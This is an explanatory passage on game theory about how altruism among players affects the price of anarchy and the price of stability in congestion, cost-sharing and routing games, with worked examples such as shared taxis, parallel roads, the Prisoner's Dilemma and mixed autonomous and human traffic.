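Suppose ten people can share either of two facilities, one costing 1 euro and the other 20 euros. If all ten use the expensive one, each pays 2 euros. Someone who switched to the cheap one would save 1 euro, but the other nine would pay 2 euros more in total because they would have to cover the leaver's share. At α = 0.5, the leaver counts this harm of 2 euros as 1, which cancels the saving. Everyone using the expensive facility is therefore an equilibrium, even though the group pays 20 euros instead of 1. With α below 0.5, people would leave, and everyone using the cheap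 facility would be the only pure equilibrium.

If everyone is a full altruist, the group can stay at the expensive facility however much it costs. The first person to leave raises the group's total cost by 1 euro, because the group then pays for both facilities. Later departures don't change the total until the last person leaves and the group stops paying for the expensive one. So a full altruist who considers only their own move stays.

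The upper bound follows from the same idea. When a player leaves a facility that others still use, they take over its share of the cost, so at altruism level α the player counts only 1 − α of that share as a saving. At an equilibrium s, (1 − α) times what the player pays therefore cannot exceed what it would pay by switching to its strategy in the optimum s*. That payment is at most the full cost of the facilities in that strategy, which is at most n times the player's share of them in the optimum. Summing over all players gives (1 − α)·C(s) ≤ n·C(s*).

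Whether altruism makes the worst equilibrium worse in cost-sharing games depends on how players take the group's costs into account. Chen and colleagues mention work by Elias and colleagues (2010) on network design games, in which a similar measure called social awareness improved the price of anarchy.

### Games where altruism makes no difference

In some games, the worst case is the same at every altruism level. In valid utility games, which Adrian Vetta introduced in 2002, players seek benefits instead of avoiding costs. They choose items from a common set, such as sites for shops, and social welfare depends only on which items at least one player has chosen. Adding an item never reduces welfare, but it adds less when many have already been chosen. Each player's payoff is at least the amount by which its participation raises welfare, and the payoffs sum to at most the total welfare. Because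 higher values are better in these games, the price of anarchy is the best possible welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium.

Chen and colleagues proved that this ratio is 2 whatever the players' altruism levels, even if the levels differ. Suppose a player could switch to its part in the optimum. A selfish player considers its new payoff, which would be at least the welfare that its new items add to what the others have chosen. A full altruist considers the change in total welfare, and a little algebra gives the same lower limit on its incentive. Any mixture of the two has the same limit, so the ratio does not depend on α.

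The rest of the proof uses diminishing returns. If players added their optimal items one at a time to everything chosen at equilibrium, welfare would rise by at least the optimum minus the equilibrium welfare. At equilibrium, each player's payoff must be at least the gain from adding that player's item, and the payoffs add up to no more than the equilibrium welfare. So the equilibrium welfare is at least the optimum minus the equilibrium welfare, and therefore at least half the optimum.

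An example with two vans and two villages reaches this limit. Welfare is the number of villages served. The red van serves either village A or village B and always earns 1. The blue van either serves A or stays at home, and it earns 1 only if it serves A while the red van serves B. Suppose the red van is at A and the blue van is at home. If only the red van moved to B, welfare would stay at 1 and neither van's earnings would change. The same is true if only the blue van moved to A. Neither move helps anyone, so altruists have no more reason to make it than selfish players do. Welfare would rise to 2 only if both vans moved.

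| Price of anarchy | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic games, linear delays | 2.50 | 2.67 | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3 |
| Fair cost-sharing, ten players | 10 | 13.3 | 20 | 40 | no limit |
| Valid utility games | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

### Full altruists and local optima

The price of anarchy can exceed 1 even when every player tries to minimise the social cost. Chen and colleagues explain this by comparing full altruists to a local search algorithm, which makes small improvements to a solution until no small change helps. For full altruists, a small change is one player's change of strategy. A pure equilibrium is therefore a local optimum of the social cost, which may be much worse than the global optimum. Algorithms researchers call the worst ratio between the two the locality gap, so the figure of 3 for linear congestion games also limits how badly this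 kind of search can do.

Milchtaich gives an example in which neither player even slows the other down. Two drivers travel from a suburb to a town, either through a village or by a bypass that takes 5 minutes for one car and 10 if both use it. Each half of the village route has a fast road, which takes 1 minute for one car and 4 if both use it, and a slow road, which takes 3 minutes for one car and 6 for two. Suppose one driver takes the fast road before the village and the slow one after it, while the other does the reverse. Each trip takes 4 minutes, for a total of 8. If one driver took both fast roads and the other took the bypass, the trips would take 2 and 5 minutes, for a total of 7.

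Neither driver has a reason to start this change alone. A driver who moved to the bypass would lose a minute and help nobody, because the two cars share no road. A driver who joined the other on a fast road would lose a minute and delay the other by three minutes. The arrangement is therefore an equilibrium at every altruism level. Milchtaich used this example to refute a 2008 technical report that concluded that full altruists always reach the optimum on networks of this general type.

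Without the bypass, the village network has flow monotonicity, as singleton games do. With semiconvex delays, every equilibrium for full altruists would then be optimal. Adding one more parallel road removes flow monotonicity.

### Milchtaich's reply

These results describe the worst equilibrium, which players may be unlikely to reach. In *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, Milchtaich (2012) argued that altruism has perverse effects only at equilibria that lack a particular kind of stability.

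In his definition, players switch one at a time from an equilibrium to some alternative combination of strategies, and each player's move changes its perceived payoff by some amount. Later movers may have very different incentives from the first, because others have already moved. The equilibrium is stable if, for every nearby alternative, the movers lose on average over all the orders in which they could move. It is definitely unstable if they gain on average. It is globally stable if they lose on average for every alternative, not only nearby ones.

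The main theorem describes how welfare at one equilibrium changes as α rises. All players must have the same α and be able to change their strategies by small amounts, such as by producing slightly more or choosing an option slightly more often. As α changes, the equilibrium must move continuously without repeatedly returning to the same strategy, and its welfare must vary smoothly enough. Under these conditions, welfare rises with α if the equilibrium is stable throughout and falls if it is definitely unstable throughout.

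More altruism can lower contributions to a public good in equilibrium. Suppose each member of a very large population decides what part of one unit of wealth to contribute, and average contributions of y produce a public good worth y + y² to everyone. People give weight α to the public good and 1 − α to their own payoff. An extra unit of contributions adds 1 + 2y to the public good, so a person is indifferent about how much to contribute when α(1 + 2y) = 1 − α. This condition gives an equilibrium with average contributions of 0.67 at α = 0.3, but only 0.25 at α = 0.4.

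But this equilibrium is a tipping point. If contributions rise slightly above it, everyone wants to give everything, and if they fall slightly below it, everyone wants to give nothing. Both extremes are also equilibria. Altruism lowers the tipping point from 0.67 to 0.25, so smaller contributions are enough to make everyone want to give everything. Milchtaich's reply is convincing in this case because altruism in practice makes a good result easier to reach.

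He found both effects in a market where two firms produce the same good at no cost. At each value of α near zero there are two equilibria, one with high output and low profits and a better one with lower output and higher profits. As the firms give more weight to each other's profits, output falls and profits rise at the better equilibrium, but output rises and profits fall at the worse one. Only the better equilibrium is stable. Milchtaich later showed that this market is equivalent to a congestion game in which players can split their traffic, so altruism can have both effects in that game too.

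### Where the reply does not help

The theorem about gradual changes doesn't apply when a player must choose between whole routes or whole machines, because no strategy is close to any other. For such games, Milchtaich compares outcomes at two altruism levels. If the movers do not gain on average for any alternative, at either level, the outcome at the higher level is at least as good. In games with a potential, only outcomes that minimise the potential meet this condition. The equilibrium with a total of 27 in the three-player game does not minimise it, so it counts as unstable.

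Despite this kind of instability, each full altruist strictly prefers to stay at 27 as long as the others do, after the small change that removed the tie, so best-response dynamics that start there never leave. The reply therefore does not refute the bounds for atomic games, but it gives a reason to doubt their relevance if some process, such as trial and error with occasional mistakes, tends to lead players to the lowest potential.

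An unstable equilibrium may also be the only one. Milchtaich describes a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal prizes that has a single equilibrium at each α from 0 up to 0.5. At that equilibrium, each player loses an average of 0.41 points per round when both are selfish and 0.44 when both have α = 0.4. He also describes games in which the equilibrium is neither stable nor definitely unstable, and in these welfare can rise or fall as α increases.

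Stability in Milchtaich's sense depends on players' incentives, and it differs from stability under a particular process of learning or evolution. One standard process is the replicator dynamic, in which strategies that earn more than average spread through a population. He reports that an equilibrium can be stable under this dynamic while altruism makes everyone worse off.

### Other cases of harmful altruism

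Economists and biologists have found the same effect outside congestion games. Milchtaich's earlier article *Comparative statics of games between relatives* shows that two related animals can both end up worse off when each maximises its inclusive fitness than when each pursues only its own reproductive success. An animal's inclusive fitness is its own reproductive success plus its relative's success weighted by how closely the two are related.

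Corts, in *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (2006), used a simple game to criticise the idea that people raise social welfare by seeking to maximise others' welfare as well as their own. He found that altruism can create coordination problems that selfish people do not have, as happened to Ann and Ben. Even without a coordination problem, people who care about others, but less than about themselves, can produce lower total welfare than selfish people.

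A game between a sister and a brother shows how the second problem can arise. She decides whether to promise to cover his losses, and at the same time he decides whether to be careful or reckless. The table gives her payoff first and his second.

| | Brother is careful | Brother is reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Sister makes no promise | 0, 0 | 0, −10 |
| Sister promises to cover him | −1, 3 | −8, 7 |

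If both are selfish, she makes no promise, he is careful, and the total is 0. At α = 0.5, she makes the promise whatever he does. If he is careful, the promise lowers her payoff by 1 and raises his by 3, which she counts as 1.5. If he is reckless, it lowers hers by 8 and raises his by 17, which she counts as 8.5. Given her promise, being reckless raises his payoff by 4 and lowers hers by 7, which he counts as only 3.5. So he is reckless, and the total is −1. Full altruists would reach a total of 2, because he would count her whole loss of 7 and be careful.

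The siblings with α = 0.5 have only one equilibrium, and each strictly prefers not to leave it, but it fails Milchtaich's global test. If they moved one at a time to the selfish outcome, the gains would outweigh the losses on average, almost entirely because the brother would gain 10 by becoming careful after his sister had withdrawn her promise. But she would have to withdraw it while he was still reckless, which she is unwilling to do at α = 0.5.

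## How much altruism makes the best outcome stable?

Games in which altruism worsens the worst equilibrium often also have a much better one. In linear congestion games and fair cost-sharing games, the price of anarchy rises with the altruism level α, but Chen and colleagues proved upper bounds on the price of stability that fall as α rises and reach 1 for full altruists.

### Bounds from the potential

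When all players have the same α, the game's potential is again the blend

B = (1 − α)Φ + αC,

where Φ is Rosenthal's potential and C is the social cost. The outcome with the lowest B is therefore an equilibrium. The best equilibrium costs no more than this one, so any limit on its cost also limits the price of stability.

Take a resource whose delay equals its number of users, x. It adds x² to C and 1 + 2 + … + x = (x² + x)/2 to Φ, so it adds

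((1 + α)/2)·x² + ((1 − α)/2)·x

to B. For whole numbers, x is never more than x², so this lies between (1 + α)/2 times x² and x² itself. A fixed delay adds the same amount to Φ as to C and doesn't disturb these limits. Now let s be the outcome with the lowest B and s* the optimum. Then

C(s) ≤ (2/(1 + α))·B(s) ≤ (2/(1 + α))·B(s*) ≤ (2/(1 + α))·C(s*).

The price of stability is therefore at most 2/(1 + α). At α = 0 this bound is 2, but Apt and Schäfer cite a result of Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis that improves it to about 1.58.

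In a cost-sharing game, a facility with price p and x users adds p to C and p·Hₓ to Φ, where Hₓ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/x is the harmonic number. Hₓ grows slowly and is only 2.93 for ten users. With n players, B lies between C and [(1 − α)Hₙ + α]·C, and the same steps show that the price of stability is at most (1 − α)Hₙ + α.

| Upper bound on the price of stability | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
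|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic games, linear delays | 2 | 1.60 | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |
| Fair cost-sharing, ten players | 2.93 | 2.45 | 1.96 | 1.48 | 1 |

In a cost-sharing game with ten players and α = 0.5, the best equilibrium always costs less than twice the optimum, although the worst can cost 20 times the optimum.

### A shared taxi

Carla, Dan and Eve can share a taxi for 12 euros or go home separately. Going alone costs Carla 1.90 euros, Dan 2.90 and Eve 11.90. Suppose they all have α = 0.5 and start by sharing, at 4 euros each. Carla would save 2.10 by leaving, and the other two would pay 4 euros more between them, which she counts as 2, so she leaves. Dan now pays 6 euros. He would save 3.10 by leaving, and Eve would pay 6 more, which he counts as 3, so he leaves too. Eve then saves 10 cents by giving up the taxi. The only pure equilibrium is for everyone to travel separately, at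 a total of 16.70 euros, or 1.39 times the optimum.

The bound for three players at this α is 1.42. The ratio approaches this bound as the separate fares approach 2, 3 and 12 euros. Similar examples exist for any number of players and any α below 1, so no better bound is possible for cost-sharing games as a whole.

But if α is at least 0.525, Carla stays. Sharing is then an equilibrium, and the price of stability in this game drops to 1. Apt and Schäfer observe that the known bounds approach 1 only as players become full altruists, although the price of stability in each game reaches 1 before that point.

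### The selfishness level

Apt and Schäfer call this kind of threshold a game's selfishness level. It is the smallest added weight a on total welfare at which some optimal outcome is a pure Nash equilibrium, and it corresponds to α = a/(1 + a).

When one player could gain by changing strategy at an optimal outcome, the weight needed to prevent that change is the player's gain divided by the loss to the group as a whole. The largest of these ratios is the weight needed to keep the optimum stable. Carla gains 2.10 and the group loses 1.90, so a is about 1.11. The equivalent α is simpler to find. It is the player's gain divided by the harm to everyone else, which here is 2.10/4 = 0.525. If there are several optimal outcomes, the answer is the smallest weight that keeps at least one of them stable.

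No weight can make an optimum stable if a player gains by moving from it to another optimum, since the group loses nothing. In Matching Pennies, every outcome has the same total and some player always gains by switching, so the selfishness level is infinite. In a finite game with a potential, the level is always finite, because no player gains by moving from the optimum with the lowest potential to another optimum. If a weight is large enough to make an optimum stable, every larger weight also makes it stable.

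The selfishness level and the price of stability measure different things. Suppose two players get 1 each if both cooperate and y each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 + x and the other gets 0, where x and y are both between 0 and 1. Defecting against a cooperator gains x and lowers the other player's payoff by 1, so cooperation becomes stable at α = x. For selfish players the price of stability is 1/y, so either measure can change while the other stays fixed.

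| Game | Selfishness level, a | Equivalent α |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, n players | 1/(2n − 3) | 1/(2n − 2) |
| Public goods with multiplier c, up to n | (1 − c/n)/(c − 1) | (n − c)/(c(n − 1)) |
| Cost-sharing, one facility each (upper bound) | pₘₐₓ/(2pₘᵢₙ) − 1, or 0 if negative | 1 − 2pₘᵢₙ/pₘₐₓ, or 0 if negative |
| Cournot competition, tragedy of the commons | infinite | 1 |

In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises every other player's by 2. Keeping everyone cooperating requires α = 1/2 with two players but only 1/18 with ten, because each cooperator then helps nine others.

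The public goods game is Ledyard's envelope experiment with any multiplier c in place of 2. His four students needed α = 1/3, but 100 students would need 0.495 with the same doubling, because a dollar produces the same total benefit in a larger group but less of it comes back to the giver. If c is larger than n, even selfish players gain by giving, so the required α is 0. Large groups gave more in Ledyard's survey, but this does not contradict the result, because each member still got 30 cents back per dollar, so the multiplier grew with the group.

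The cost-sharing figures depend on the prices of the most expensive and cheapest facilities, pₘₐₓ and pₘᵢₙ, not on the number of players. If pₘₐₓ is at most twice pₘᵢₙ, an optimum is stable even for selfish players.

### Why the level can be infinite

Two herders share a pasture, and each decides how much to graze. Each unit of grazing is worth 1 minus the total amount, so the best total is 1/2, with a combined value of 1/4. If each herder grazes 1/4 and one then adds a small amount δ, that herder gains δ/4 − δ² and the other loses δ/4. The gain divided by the harm is 1 − 4δ, which approaches 1 as δ shrinks. For any α below 1, a herder therefore benefits from some small increase, and only full altruists keep to the optimum.

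The general reason is that total value is flat at its peak. A small step away from the peak barely reduces the total but transfers a noticeable amount from one player to another. The same calculation applies to Cournot competition, because firms choose how much to produce and a larger total output lowers the price for all of them. The optimum in this case counts only the firms' profits, so it is the output a cartel would choose, at the buyers' expense.

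A game can have an infinite selfishness level even when its equilibria are close to optimal. In equilibrium the two herders graze 2/(3 + α) in total. Selfish herders get 89 per cent of the best possible value, herders with α = 0.5 get 98 per cent, and those with α = 0.9 get 99.9 per cent. The selfishness level is still infinite because it depends only on whether the optimum itself is stable, not on how close the equilibrium comes to it.

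### A Prisoner's Dilemma at every altruism level

In the usual two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Against a cooperator, defecting gains 2 and costs the other player 3, so it is worthwhile if α is below 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 4, so it is worthwhile if α is above 1/4. This gives three ranges:

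- Below α = 1/4, both players defect and the total is 2.
- Between 1/4 and 2/3, one player cooperates and the other defects, for a total of 5. There are two equilibria of this kind, and the players have to settle who gets 5 and who gets nothing.
- Above 2/3, both cooperate and the total is 6.

The selfishness level is a = 2, which corresponds to α = 2/3. Two selfish players would have the same incentives under a reward exchange in which each keeps 0.6 of its reward and gives the other 0.4. A lone defector would then keep 0.6 × 5 = 3, which is what each player gets when both cooperate.

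### The self-interest level

Willis and colleagues define the symmetrical self-interest level as the largest share of its own reward that every agent can keep while cooperation remains a dominant strategy, meaning that cooperating is at least as good as defecting whatever the others do. The definition applies to social dilemmas in normal form (games that can be written as a table of payoffs) where each extra cooperator raises the total payoff. For larger games, researchers estimate the level with learning agents.

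In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the self-interest level is 0.6, which agrees with the selfishness level. In a Stag Hunt the two measures disagree. Suppose two hunters get 4 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone cooperator gets 0 and the other hunter gets 3. Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium for selfish hunters, so the selfishness level is 0. But a hunter who expects the other to defect would lose 1 by cooperating, while the other would gain 2. Cooperation becomes dominant only at α = 1/2, where each hunter keeps two thirds of its reward.

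Players can often keep more of their rewards if they can give different shares to different players. Suppose three players sit in a circle, and each can either earn 1 by defecting or give 3 to the next player by cooperating. Under equal exchange, each can keep at most 3/5. If each player instead gives 1/4 of its reward to the one neighbour whose choice affects it, and nothing to the other player, it keeps 3/4. A cooperator then gets back a quarter of the 3 it gave, which equals the 3/4 it would have kept from defecting.

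Willis and colleagues define the general self-interest level as the largest share that the agent who keeps least can retain under any contract that makes cooperation dominant. In larger circles it stays at 3/4, while the share kept under equal exchange falls to 3/(n + 2), or 1/4 for ten players. The α corresponding to equal exchange is 1/3 in every circle, and the kept share falls only because each player gives most of what it shares to players whose choices don't affect its payoff. In a game where each cooperator's 3 is split equally among all the other players, unequal contracts don't let the agent who keeps least retain more than equal exchange does.

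A linear program can find the best contract, but it needs a constraint for every player and every combination of the others' choices. In a test on a laptop, the running time roughly tripled with each extra player and reached 86 seconds with 17 players.

Willis and colleagues object that the selfishness level does not explain where the extra reward comes from. But Apt and Schäfer do account for it, by scaling all the payoffs down until they add up to the original total. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this gives each player 0.6 of its own reward and 0.4 of the other's, which is the same contract. The more important differences are that Willis and colleagues require dominance and allow unequal shares.

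### What players believe about each other

The thresholds of 1/4 and 2/3 apply when a player knows what the other will do. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, calculated how they change when each player knows only its own α. Let q be the chance a player gives to the other cooperating. In the same Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating costs the player 1 + q on average and benefits the other by 4 − q. The player therefore cooperates if α is at least

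(1 + q)/(4 − q).

The altruism threshold for cooperation is 1/4 for a player who is sure the other will defect, 3/7 at even odds, and 2/3 for one who is sure the other will cooperate. Trust raises the threshold because a player gains 2 by exploiting a cooperator but loses only 1 by cooperating with a defector.

Suppose each player thinks the other's α is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The only belief consistent with the players' behavior is that the other cooperates with probability q = 0.55, and everyone with α above 0.45 cooperates. Two players with α = 0.5 will then both cooperate, although either would defect if it were sure the other would cooperate. Uncertainty can therefore support cooperation at levels of altruism that would otherwise be too low.

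The effect reverses when fear outweighs temptation. In Hashidate's example, mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator loses 2. The threshold is (2 − q)/(2 + q), which falls from 1 to 1/3 as trust (q) grows. If α is uniformly distributed between 1/3 and 1, universal cooperation and universal defection are both equilibria.

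Hashidate attributes this to private information, but the same two outcomes are equilibria when both players know that α is 0.5. Universal defection is also unstable in the example. If players expect even a 1 per cent chance of cooperation, 1.5 per cent of them have reason to cooperate, which justifies a higher expectation, and so on until everyone cooperates.

Hashidate also argues that players who doubt their own beliefs will assume the worst about others and stop cooperating. The argument relies on a simplification that leaves out how the other player responds, and it conflicts with the threshold formula. Under that formula, a more pessimistic player needs less altruism to cooperate when temptation is larger than fear, so doubt should undermine cooperation only when fear is larger.

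The paper is theoretical, but it compares its model with an experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016). When they raised the reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, with the other payoffs fixed, the cooperation rate rose from 23 to 60 per cent. In the model, the α required at even odds falls from 0.71 to 0.20 over the same range. The rise in cooperation is consistent with the model, but many other theories would predict it too.

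### Stable does not mean reached

The Traveler's Dilemma, which Apt and Schäfer also analyse, shows that a stable optimum can guarantee very little. Two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, each player gets that amount. If they differ, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2. For selfish players, the only equilibrium is for both to name 2, because a player does best by naming one less than the other whenever the other names more than 2.

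When both players name 100, a player who switches to 99 gains 1 and lowers the other's payoff by 3, so the optimum becomes stable at α = 1/3. Every other matching pair is also stable at that level, because undercutting has the same effects there. Naming a higher number than the other player lowers one's own payoff by 2 and raises the other's by 2, which nobody with α below 1 will do. Altruism therefore increases the number of equilibria from one to 99. The price of stability drops from 50 to 1, but the price of anarchy stays at 50.

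Players can fail to coordinate even when every equilibrium they are considering is optimal. Willis and colleagues describe a three-player game in which the total reward is highest when exactly two players cooperate. If each keeps 3/5 of its reward, all three ways of choosing the defector are equilibria, but the players still have to agree on one. Equal exchange of rewards cannot help them choose, because it leaves all three in identical positions. An unequal contract can make one of the three outcomes dominant, but the players must choose the defector before they sign it, and the share they can keep falls to 3/11.

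## What happens when only some players are altruistic?

When the three drivers all have the same α, they reach the planner's arrangement once α exceeds 1/10. They also reach it if one driver is a full altruist and the other two are selfish. The selfish drivers use the main road whatever the altruist does. The altruist won't join them as the third car, so it takes the bypass. The group's total travel time is then the lowest possible, but the altruist travels for 32 minutes and the other two for 20 each.

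### Parallel roads

A minority of altruists also helps in larger games if everyone chooses one road from the same set of parallel roads. Chen and colleagues proved that with continuous traffic and convex delays, total travel time in the worst equilibrium is at most 1/ᾱ times the lowest possible, where ᾱ is the average altruism level. This ratio has no upper limit when all drivers are selfish, but if a fifth are full altruists and the rest are selfish, ᾱ is 0.2 and the ratio is at most 5.

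Linear delays allow a better bound. Let ρ(α) be the price of anarchy when everyone has level α, which for linear delays is 4/(3 + 2α − α²). In a mixed population, the price of anarchy is at most 1 divided by the average of 1/ρ(α) over all drivers. A selfish driver contributes 3/4 to this average and a full altruist contributes 1, so if a share ᾱ are full altruists and the rest are selfish, the bound is

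1 / (ᾱ + (1 − ᾱ)·3/4) = 4/(3 + ᾱ).

The proof treats the two groups separately. The altruists' roads carry no more traffic than they would in some optimal arrangement, so no time is wasted there. The selfish drivers play a separate game on what is left, and their total time in that game is at most 4/3 of the best possible. They also have the fastest roads, so their share of the total time is at most their share of the traffic, 1 − ᾱ. The optimal total time is therefore at least ᾱ + (1 − ᾱ)·3/4 of the equilibrium total.

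### An even spread or a split

For a given average level of altruism, this bound is lowest when all drivers are equally altruistic and highest when they are split into full altruists and selfish drivers. Suppose a narrow road takes 2x hours when it carries a share x of the traffic, and a wide road always takes 1 hour. If half the drivers are selfish, they all take the narrow road, which then also takes 1 hour, and the altruists take the wide road. The total travel time is 1, whereas the optimum is 7/8, with only a quarter of the traffic on the narrow road. The altruists can't reduce the total further because they are all on the wide road already, and the selfish drivers gain nothing by switching. The ratio of 8/7 equals the bound. If everyone had α = 0.5 instead, a third of the traffic would use the narrow road and the total would be 8/9, less than 2 per cent above the optimum.

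In general, the first steps away from selfishness do the most good. With linear delays, 1/ρ(α) rises from 0.75 to about 0.94 as α goes from 0 to 0.5, but only from 0.94 to 1 as α goes from 0.5 to 1. Making one driver selfish and another fully altruistic therefore loses more than it gains. Chen and colleagues proved that 1/ρ(α) is concave for every class of delay functions. For any fixed equilibrium flow and alternative flow, the expression that limits 1/ρ is a straight line in α. The worst case is the minimum of all these lines, which is concave. For the class of all convex delays, 1/ρ(α) = α, so the spread of α makes no difference and the bound is 1/ᾱ.

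This compares worst cases, and in a particular game a split can be better. On Pigou's original roads, where the narrow one takes x hours, Gupta and Banerjee (2019), in *Modeling and Analysis of Heterogeneous Traffic Networks with Anarchists and Socialist Traffic*, found that traffic stays optimal as long as at most half of it is selfish. If a larger share s is selfish, the ratio of total travel time to the optimum is (4/3)(1 − s + s²). With half the drivers selfish and half fully altruistic, the total is 3/4 of an hour, compared with 7/9 if everyone has α = 0.5. The altruists have longer trips than the selfish drivers, however. When three quarters of the traffic is selfish, selfish drivers take 45 minutes and altruists take an hour.

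Players sometimes benefit from their own altruism. *Unilateral Altruism in Network Routing Games with Atomic Players* (2011) describes a two-user routing game in which one user becomes altruistic and ends up much better off at equilibrium. The altruist can gain only if the other user changes its routes in response, since a selfish user at equilibrium is already doing the best it can against the other's current choice. A single driver in continuous traffic can't gain this way because one driver is too small to change what others do.

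### Jobs on machines

For a finite number of jobs on machines with linear delays, Chen and colleagues proved that if a share ᾱ of the players are full altruists and the rest are selfish, the price of anarchy for pure equilibria is at most

(4 − 2ᾱ)/(3 − ᾱ).

The proof again separates machines with at least one altruist from those with none. If γ is the fraction of the total time spent on machines without altruists, the ratio is at most 4/(4 − γ). In continuous traffic, γ cannot exceed the selfish share, 1 − ᾱ. With whole jobs, γ can exceed this share because a selfish player who moved to an altruist's machine would slow that machine down, so the player may stay put even if its job takes up to twice as long as the jobs there. With this factor of two, γ is at most 2(1 − ᾱ)/(2 − ᾱ), which gives the bound.

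| Upper bound on the price of anarchy, parallel resources | ᾱ = 0 | ᾱ = 0.25 | ᾱ = 0.5 | ᾱ = 0.75 | ᾱ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous traffic, linear, even spread | 1.33 | 1.16 | 1.07 | 1.02 | 1 |
| Continuous traffic, linear, split | 1.33 | 1.23 | 1.14 | 1.07 | 1 |
| Continuous traffic, any convex delays | no limit | 4 | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Whole jobs, linear, even spread | 1.33 | 1.23 | 1.14 | 1.07 | 1 |
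| Whole jobs, linear, split | 1.33 | 1.27 | 1.20 | 1.11 | 1 |

Linear delays guarantee that a pure equilibrium exists, but with other delays a mixed population may have none.

Chen and colleagues also have a general result about smoothness bounds, such as the bound of 7 for linear congestion games with both types. In any class of games, this bound is highest for some population in which every player is either selfish or fully altruistic, though that population may contain only one of the two types.

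### One authority in control of some of the traffic

A group of full altruists resembles a fleet run by a benevolent authority. In Stackelberg routing, the authority controls a share λ of the traffic and commits to its routes before the selfish drivers choose theirs. Given any equilibrium between altruists and selfish drivers, the authority can send its cars along the routes the altruists took, and the selfish drivers will have no reason to move. Chen and colleagues note that every bound for continuous traffic with these two types therefore also applies to Stackelberg routing, if the authority chooses well.

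On parallel roads, this gives the bound 1/λ, which Tim Roughgarden had already proved in 2004 by showing how to find suitable routes. For linear delays it gives 4/(3 + λ), a slight improvement on a bound by Swamy (2007). When the authority controls half the traffic, Swamy's bound is 1.17 and the new one is 1.14. Chen and colleagues' proof shows that a good plan exists but does not construct one. Roughgarden's work implies that finding the best plan is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows.

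The guarantee does not hold in general networks. Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer proved in 2007 that the ratio to the optimum can be arbitrarily large however small the selfish share, even if all drivers have the same origin and destination. No plan by the authority can prevent this, so altruists can't either. The argument for parallel roads relied on dividing the roads between the two groups, but in a larger network altruists may have to share links with selfish drivers on every route they could take.

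The guarantees are better when delays rise only linearly. *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks* (2022) gives a worst-case bound for networks of any shape with linear delays, where an authority routes the autonomous cars and people drive the rest. It extends an existing strategy called SCALE, in which the authority sends every route the same fraction of its optimal traffic. The paper also proves that this routing lowers the network's price of anarchy, but leaves open how close its bound is to the true worst case.

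### The perversity index

The price of anarchy compares an equilibrium with the optimum. A planner deciding whether to make some cars altruistic also needs to know whether the result could be worse than leaving everyone selfish. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) measures this with the perversity index. For a class of games, the index is the highest possible ratio of total equilibrium travel time when some traffic is altruistic to total equilibrium travel time when the same traffic is all selfish. An index of 1 means that altruists never increase total travel time.

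Suppose half the traffic is altruistic self-driving cars and half is selfish human drivers. The human drivers can take any of three roads, but the self-driving cars are not allowed on the third.

| Road | Hours when it carries a share x | Open to |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain road | 2 | everyone |
| Main road | 2x | everyone |
| Old road | 1 | human drivers only |

If all the cars were selfish, half would take the main road and half the old road. Every trip would take 1 hour, for a total travel time of 1, which is also the optimum given the restriction.

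Now suppose the self-driving cars are full altruists. When the main road carries half the traffic, each car there takes 1 hour and adds another hour to everyone else's total. An altruist therefore counts the main road as 2 hours, the same as the mountain road, and is willing to take either. If all the altruists take the mountain road, the human drivers can fill the space they leave on the main road. The altruists then spend 2 hours each and the humans still spend 1, for a total of 1.5. The altruists leave the main road to spare other drivers a delay that those drivers could have avoided, without losing any time, by taking the mountain road themselves.

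In this version there are also better equilibria, because both groups are indifferent between two roads. But if the old road takes 1.01 hours, the human drivers strictly prefer the main road and the bad equilibrium becomes the only one. The total is then 1.5, compared with 1.01 if everyone were selfish. An authority controlling the self-driving cars could bring the total down to 1.01 by keeping them on the main road. It can plan for the human drivers' response, whereas each altruist takes the current traffic as given.

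Brown proved that this is the worst case for linear delays on any series-parallel network, meaning one built up by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. For polynomial delays of degree up to p with nonnegative coefficients, the perversity index is exactly

1 + p·m,

where m is the share of the smaller group, altruistic or selfish. The index is highest when the two groups are equal, at 1 + p/2, and falls to 1 as either group vanishes. In the example, the harm needs altruists who take the slow road and selfish drivers who take their places, so the smaller group limits it.

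The proof combines two upper bounds. The first uses a result by Sekar and colleagues (2019) that on series-parallel networks, selfish drivers as a group are no worse off with altruists present than if everyone were selfish. Each altruist's trip takes at most p + 1 times as long as a trip in all-selfish traffic, because a road's perceived delay is never more than p + 1 times its actual delay. If a share m of drivers are altruists, total travel time is therefore at most (1 − m) + m(p + 1) = 1 + pm times the all-selfish total. The second bound covers the case where the selfish group is smaller. It starts from the fact that altruists alone would choose the optimum, and it limits how far a few selfish drivers can push the total above the all-selfish level.

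The index grows in proportion to p, while the price of anarchy for selfish traffic grows only like p/log p. At worst, mixing the two types can therefore do more harm than selfishness alone.

| Degree of the delays | Highest perversity index | Price of anarchy, all selfish | Altruistic shares for which the index is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 33% to 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.63 | 31% to 69% |
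| 3 | 2.5 | 1.90 | 30% to 70% |
| 4 | 3 | 2.15 | 29% to 71% |

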